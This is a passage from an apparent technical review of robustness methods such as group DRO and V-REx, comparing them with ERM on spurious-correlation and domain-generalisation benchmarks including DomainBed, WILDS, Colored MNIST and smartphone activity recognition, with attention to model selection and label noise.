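Yang and colleagues found that people without group labels do much better by choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class. Over six datasets, this rule came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points for overall accuracy. It works when the failures are concentrated in one class, as with blond men in CelebA, but it can miss a complete failure. In the symmetric datasets of the reproducibility study, a model that uses only the spurious feature has 98% accuracy in both classes and 0% in both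 minority groups. A few hundred labelled validation examples from the rare groups would reveal this.

### When is group DRO worth its cost?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example (162,770 for CelebA), while DFR needs group labels only for a small held-out set. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, balancing or DFR does about as well as group DRO or better, so the worst-case objective adds little there. Balancing, DFR and an ERM model tuned for worst-group accuracy are therefore sensible methods to try first.

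MultiNLI is the clearest case for going beyond balancing to group DRO. The spurious feature affects a small part of the data, the task needs many examples, and balancing leaves a gap of several points in every comparison, far more than the variation between seeds. The group labels also need no manual annotation, because a program can search each sentence for negation words. However, even the smallest group in MultiNLI has 1,521 training examples. Group DRO can still help when the smallest group has only eight, but two validation images per group are too few to tell whether it has.

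Raising worst-group accuracy can also make a model worse in other ways. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that group DRO lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 91.4%. When the ERM model labelled someone blond, it was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 61.5% for group DRO. Balanced sampling, loss weighting and DFR all had nearly the same drop, so these simpler methods do not avoid it. In a medical test where a positive result leads to surgery, the extra false alarms could outweigh the benefit to the worst group.

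## When do V-REx and group DRO beat ERM on unseen domains?

Group DRO's gains on Waterbirds and MultiNLI were on test data containing the same groups as the training data. On domains absent from training, such as a new hospital, neither group DRO nor V-REx reliably beats ERM. V-REx beats ERM by a wide margin on Colored MNIST, but only when researchers choose its settings using data from the test domain.

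### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because papers on domain generalisation used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, which made their results hard to compare. It has seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles from 0 to 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
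| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product images, real photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Four locations of wildlife cameras | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, including infographics and quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

In DomainBed, each domain takes a turn as the test domain while the method trains on the others. Group DRO treats each training domain as a group. For every method and test domain, DomainBed runs the search described earlier, with 20 random combinations of settings and three repetitions. Comparing nine methods this way required training 45,900 networks.

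For the two MNIST datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained a small network from random weights. For the other five, they took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

A rule then has to pick one of the 20 combinations. DomainBed offers three:

- **Training-domain validation** holds back 20% of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back data.
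- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. It picks the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrains with them on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation**, also called the oracle, picks the model with the highest accuracy on a held-back 20% of the test domain. To limit how much the method learns about that domain, DomainBed checks only the final checkpoint of each of the 20 runs.

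Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark methods, because the test domain is supposed to be unseen. They also argue that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless its developers specify how to choose its settings.

### Results by dataset

The first DomainBed release did not include V-REx. Krueger and colleagues ran it themselves on the four datasets that needed the least compute and reported the results in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reprinted later results for all three methods from DomainBed's official repository. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The 2020 columns use training-domain validation, and the repository figures probably do too, judging by their scores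 on Colored MNIST.

| Dataset | ERM, 2020 | Group DRO, 2020 | V-REx, Krueger and colleagues | ERM, later | Group DRO, later | V-REx, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.1 ± 0.0 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 | – | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 97.9 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 0.6 | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.2 |
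| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 0.4 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.5 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 66.4 ± 0.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.3 | – | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | – | – | – | – |

In the later results, V-REx and ERM both average 70.9% across the six datasets, and group DRO averages 70.1%. On PACS, V-REx led ERM by 0.1 points in the earlier results and trailed it by 0.6 in the later ones. Its most consistent lead over ERM is on VLCS, at 0.5 and 0.8 points. The larger lead is less than twice its standard error, which is weak evidence when there are six datasets to choose from.

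Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that none of the other eight methods in their comparison beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. Some did much worse than ERM. On DomainNet, group DRO trailed by 7.5 points, far more than the standard errors. The gap was between 4 and 11 points on five of the six test domains but only 2 points on infographics. This would make sense if infographics are the hardest domain to fit, because group DRO would then give them the most weight whenever they were in the training data, and would trail ERM least when they were the test domain.

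The rest of the training setup matters more than the objective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list an earlier REx result of 71.1% on PACS, nearly 15 points below V-REx's score under DomainBed. They attribute ERM's lead over previously published methods to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. The selection rule also matters. On Terra Incognita, switching from training-domain validation to the oracle raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% and group DRO's from 47.0% to 53.1%.

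### Why V-REx scores 69% and 52% on Colored MNIST

V-REx scored 68.7% in the original Colored MNIST experiment and 52.1% under DomainBed. The two experiments chose their settings differently and counted different test domains. The original counted only the domain where colour agrees with the label on 10% of the images, whereas DomainBed averages over all three domains.

DomainBed's appendix gives accuracy for each test domain. It has no V-REx results, but IRM is a reasonable stand-in because it scored about the same as V-REx in both experiments (66.9% and 51.8%).

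| Method and selection rule | Colour agrees on 90% | Colour agrees on 80% | Colour agrees on 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, training domains | 72.7 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Group DRO, training domains | 72.7 | 73.1 | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| IRM, training domains | 72.0 | 73.2 | 10.1 | 51.8 |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3 | 73.1 | 30.0 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO, oracle | 73.3 | 72.9 | 37.4 | 61.2 |
| IRM, oracle | 72.7 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 70.2 |

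With the oracle, IRM scored 65.2% on the original test domain, close to its original 66.9%. Choosing the settings on training domains instead cut this to 10.1%. With the settings still chosen that way, the average over the three test domains was 51.8%, which hides most of the drop.

The same is almost certainly true of V-REx. All the methods in DomainBed's appendix scored between 71% and 74% on the first two test domains. If V-REx did too, its average of 52.1% means it scored only about 10% to 13% on the third, where a model that uses only colour scores 10%.

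Training-domain validation fails because it selects models that use the spurious feature. When the third domain is the test domain, a colour-only model gets 85% of the validation images right, compared with 75% for a shape-only model. A strong V-REx penalty may well produce a shape model, but the rule discards it if any of the 20 combinations produces a model that follows colour.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation also can't compare penalty weights here, because there are only two training domains and each cross-validation model trains on just one. The variance of a single risk is zero, and a single group is always the worst group, so V-REx and group DRO both reduce to ERM.

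The first two test domains reveal little about how methods handle spurious features, because even ERM gains little from using colour in training. When the 90% domain is the test domain, colour agrees with the label on 80% and 10% of the images in the two training domains, or 45% on average. When the 80% domain is the test domain, the average is 50%. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both cases.

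An average can therefore make a method look more robust than it is. Xin and colleagues developed domain-wise adversarial training (DAT), which adds the same small, harmful change to every image in a domain and trains the network to withstand it. With the oracle, DAT averaged 68.4% on Colored MNIST, close to IRM's 70.2%. But DAT scored only 47.5% on the domain where colour is misleading, compared with 65.2% for IRM.

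Someone with no data from the new domain should expect a result like the 10% in the table, not the original 69%. The oracle result applies to someone with labelled examples from that domain. DomainBed sets aside 20% of a Colored MNIST domain, about 4,700 images, which is enough to train on directly, so the advantage over ERM would matter less in that case.

### Real shifts in WILDS

DomainBed's datasets may be poor tests of what V-REx was designed to do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Colored MNIST, changing the domain alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. Koh and colleagues took the datasets in WILDS from real applications, including several where the link between a feature and the label could plausibly change. They chose settings where the validation set came from domains in neither the training nor the test data.

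They compared ERM with group DRO, IRM and CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. They did not test V-REx. The table gives test results with standard deviations. Higher results are better for every measure.

| Dataset | Task and measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animals, new cameras (macro F1) | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours, new hospital (accuracy) | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 |
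| RxRx1 | Cell images, new laboratory batches (accuracy) | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecules, new structures (average precision) | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 22.4 ± 0.6 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads, new fields (accuracy) | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 2.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments (worst-group accuracy) | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| FMoW | Land use, later years (worst-region accuracy) | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 |
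| PovertyMap | Wealth, new countries (worst-group correlation) | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 |
| Amazon | Reviews, new users (10th-percentile accuracy) | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories (accuracy) | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |

Group DRO scored lower than ERM on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was CivilComments, the only dataset that tests subpopulation shift alone, with no new domains. Sampling may explain most of group DRO's 14-point gain there, because CORAL and IRM gained about 10 points there too. Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementation drawing more examples from the minority domain.

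Group DRO fell furthest behind ERM on iWildCam, RxRx1 and OGB-MolPCBA, which have between 51 and 120,084 domains. OGB-MolPCBA has fewer than four molecules per domain on average, so a domain's average loss depends heavily on one or two difficult molecules. Such noise and real differences in difficulty between domains probably both contributed to group DRO's poor results.

ERM's accuracy on unseen domains is well below what the same kind of network can reach. When Koh and colleagues trained ERM on a mixture that included data from the test domains, test-domain accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8% on RxRx1 and from 32.3% to 48.6% on FMoW. None of the methods achieved such gains from the training domains alone.

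Some domains are harder to predict because their data are noisier, and group DRO can't help with that. Koh and colleagues examined a dataset of police stops in New York, where the task is to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so Koh and colleagues concluded that the data for those groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Before using group DRO, it is useful to check for such noise by training a model on the worst domain alone, if there is enough data.

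### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a distinction in *OoD-Bench* that helps explain why success on Colored MNIST doesn't carry over to PACS. As Xin and colleagues describe it, there are two kinds of shift in a spurious feature $z$:

- In **correlation shift**, the same values of $z$ occur in training and test, but $P(y\mid z)$ changes. Red and green occur in every domain of Colored MNIST, but they indicate different labels.
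- In **diversity shift**, the test data contain values of $z$ that never occurred in training, such as when a network trained on photos and cartoons has to classify sketches.

The argument for V-REx covers only correlation shift. It assumes that the test distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions, as in Colored MNIST, where the weights are 8 and −7. But if sketches have zero probability in every training domain, they have zero probability in every weighted sum, even one with negative weights. Equalising the risks might still remove a feature that fails on sketches, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

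Ye and colleagues classified PACS and Terra Incognita as mainly diversity shift. They classified Colored MNIST and NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts, as mainly correlation shift. If the kind of shift were all that mattered, V-REx should therefore beat ERM on NICO. The table gives accuracy from their tests, as reprinted by Xin and colleagues:

| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | V-REx | Group DRO |
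|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 71.5 ± 2.3 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 80.4 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 36.8 ± 1.1 |

V-REx did not beat ERM on NICO, so correlation shift alone isn't enough for it to help on real photographs. The training domains also have to differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label, and by enough for the penalty to detect it. NICO is only one real dataset, so this result doesn't show that V-REx never helps.

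These tests used a ResNet-18, which is smaller than DomainBed's ResNet-50. ERM scored 81.5% on PACS here and 85.5% in the later DomainBed results. This four-point difference is larger than any gap between ERM and V-REx in the PACS results above.

### Label noise

Label noise may also matter, in addition to the kind of shift. Qiao and Low found that label noise makes ERM more prone to rely on a spurious feature, which could give V-REx an advantage.

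Their analysis counts how many examples each kind of classifier has to memorise. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, the spurious feature matches the true label on a share $\gamma$ of them, and random errors flip a share $\eta$ of the labels. A classifier that uses the invariant feature perfectly must memorise only the flipped labels, $\eta n$ examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature must memorise every example where that feature disagrees with the recorded label. This happens when the label is flipped but the feature was right, or when the label is correct but the feature was wrong:

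$$\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$$

The extra share that the spurious classifier must memorise is therefore

$$\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)-\eta=(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.95$, the spurious classifier must memorise 50 extra examples if the labels are clean, but only 25 if a quarter of them are wrong. This much label noise halves the disadvantage of using the spurious feature.

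The theorem connects this count to training. Among linear classifiers that fit all the data, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Let $\lVert w_{\text{inv}}\rVert$ and $\lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert$ be the sizes of the weights that the two classifiers put on the invariant and spurious features, and let $C$ be the average cost of memorising one example. With high probability, the spurious classifier has smaller weights overall if

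$$\lVert w_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left side measures how much simpler the spurious feature is to use. More label noise or a stronger spurious correlation makes the condition easier to meet, while more data makes it harder. In simulations with 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, ERM classified the minority groups almost perfectly when the labels were clean. Adding label noise raised the error on those groups much more than on the majority, and adding data reduced it.

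With a strong penalty, IRM can resist memorisation in the same way as V-REx, by raising a loss that has become too low. Group DRO has no such mechanism, although Qiao and Low expect its focus on the worst group to slow memorisation.

Experiments on Colored MNIST matched these predictions. With almost no label noise, ERM did about as well as the other methods. As the noise increased, V-REx and IRM clearly outperformed ERM, and group DRO did slightly worse than those two. When Qiao and Low trained four times as long with 25% of labels wrong, ERM and group DRO memorised the noisy labels, but V-REx and IRM with strong penalties largely did not. Qiao and Low chose the settings using a small validation set from the test distribution, so these results have the same limitation as the original Colored MNIST experiment.

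#### Real images with added noise

Qiao and Low then tested the methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, in two versions of each. In the standard version, the four groups serve as the training domains, and every method, including ERM, can use them. In the "plus" version, there are two domains, each with half of every majority group. One domain gets a third of each minority group and the other gets two thirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, without and with 10% label noise:

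| Dataset | Added noise | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 86.7 ± 1.0 | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 87.4 ± 0.6 |
| | 10% | 61.4 ± 1.3 | 61.9 ± 0.7 | 59.2 ± 1.5 |
| Waterbirds+ | None | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 78.3 ± 0.3 |
| | 10% | 64.6 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 0.8 | 66.6 ± 0.9 |
| CelebA | None | 88.1 ± 1.2 | 87.6 ± 0.4 | 89.3 ± 0.7 |
| | 10% | 63.1 ± 1.1 | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 60.2 ± 2.0 |
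| CelebA+ | None | 71.7 ± 2.9 | 71.9 ± 2.0 | 73.9 ± 0.7 |
| | 10% | 65.4 ± 1.9 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 69.9 ± 2.0 |

Noise lowered each of the three methods' average scores by more than 18 points. On the noisy data, V-REx averaged 64.0% and ERM 63.6%. As the theory would suggest, V-REx scored highest on both noisy "plus" datasets, where the domains are mixtures of groups. But it scored lowest on both noisy standard datasets.

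Qiao and Low also added label noise to PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and used data from the test domain to select models. V-REx and IRM rarely matched ERM on these datasets, although they resisted label noise better than ERM in the synthetic experiments. The best method was Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and does not penalise differences between domains.

Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why results differ between Colored MNIST and real images. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, so it has less time to memorise wrong labels. The spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the real one. In CelebA, for example, recognising gender may be harder than recognising blond hair.

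A third possible reason is that the training domains are too similar. In Colored MNIST, colour's agreement with the label differs by 10 percentage points between the training domains. In Waterbirds+, the group sizes imply a difference of about 3 points for the background, though Qiao and Low put it below 2. V-REx penalises the squared difference in risk, so a background-only model would incur at most about a tenth of the penalty that a colour-only model incurs on Colored MNIST.

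### Smartphone sensors in 2026

The comparisons so far mostly use images, and most are several years old. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on recognising activities such as walking or climbing stairs from three seconds of a phone's motion-sensor readings.

They tested models on two kinds of new domain. In the cross-dataset test, they trained a model on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, which had different people, phones and recording procedures. In the cross-position test, they trained a model on data from phones worn at three positions on the body and tested it on a fourth position. Averaged over four network architectures, plain ERM scored about 68% on the cross-dataset test and about 48% on the cross-position test.

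Napoli and Borin compared ERM with 12 other objectives, including V-REx and group DRO. They chose settings and checkpoints with validation data from the training domains, used three seeds, and tested differences with a paired Wilcoxon test. Across datasets, none of the 12 was significantly better than ERM, and several were significantly worse. Across positions, none differed significantly from ERM.

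They also compared every setting in their search with plain ERM, not only the selected ones. The table shows the share of runs that beat plain ERM and the average difference in percentage points:

| Objective | Cross-dataset, share better | Cross-dataset, difference | Cross-position, share better | Cross-position, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 21.2% | −7.0 | 52.1% | −1.0 |
| Group DRO | 31.4% | −1.6 | 52.7% | +0.4 |

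V-REx had the largest average loss of all 12 objectives in the cross-dataset test. These averages include poorly chosen settings, so they are better evidence of how much a bad penalty weight can hurt performance than of how well a tuned model performs.

V-REx did better when combined with other changes. In the cross-position test, it reached 51.8% when the network was pretrained on unlabelled training-domain data and used convolution filters that adapt to each input. This was 4.2 points above plain ERM and the second-best result of 260 combinations. However, ERM++, a version of ERM with a classifier warm-up and parameter averaging, reached 52.5% with the same pretraining and filters, so most of the gain may have come from the other changes. Napoli and Borin also ranked the combinations by test accuracy, which favours those that scored well by chance.

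### Choosing settings without test data

The selection problem in Colored MNIST also affects realistic tasks. Napoli and Borin combined changes to the objective, the initial weights and the architecture. In their cross-dataset test, choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy on the training domains captured only 53% of the gain available from choosing with test data. In the cross-position test, it captured 26%. A rule that doesn't use test data could not capture some of the remaining gain, because they evaluated each run every 100 steps over 10,000 steps, and the best of 100 test scores is partly luck.

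Validation data from new domains can help if there are enough domains. Koh and colleagues found in WILDS that choosing models using data from new domains worked at least as well as using data from familiar ones, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite in DomainBed. Koh and colleagues suggest this may be because WILDS datasets tend to have many more domains, while the domains in DomainBed can be very unlike each other. For example, holding out one of 323 wildlife cameras for validation hardly changes the training data, but holding out sketches removes a whole style of image.

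Another option is to tune on a related task. Krueger and colleagues did this in simulated robot control, adding spurious features to the robot's observations. They tuned the methods on balancing a pole on a cart, then used the same settings for walking and for spinning an object with a finger. REx outperformed both ERM and IRM over ten runs. This is better evidence for REx than the original Colored MNIST result because the settings came from a different task. But the spurious features were artificial, and as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, transferring settings works only if the tasks are sufficiently related.

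### Do pretrained weights leak test information?

ImageNet contains over a million photographs, so a test domain of photographs may not be new to a network pretrained on it. With training-domain validation, DomainBed's ERM scored 97.8% when photos were the test domain in PACS, compared with 79.1% for sketches and 77.9% for cartoons. Photos may be easier to classify, but part of the gap could come from pretraining. If pretraining already supplies the features needed in the test domain, ERM may do well for reasons unrelated to the training domains, leaving little for V-REx or group DRO to improve.

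NICO's photographs overlap heavily with ImageNet's classes, so Xin and colleagues trained their networks on NICO from random weights, using Ye and colleagues' settings where possible. Napoli and Borin also started from random weights when they compared objectives in isolation, and they kept the test domain out of all pretraining.

Without pretrained weights, no objective was significantly better than ERM in the smartphone tests, and V-REx and group DRO trailed ERM slightly on NICO. These results suggest that leakage is not the main reason the two objectives fail to beat ERM. Leakage can still inflate absolute scores on PACS and similar datasets, so those scores are a poor guide to accuracy in a domain that the pretraining data do not cover, such as images from an unfamiliar medical scanner.
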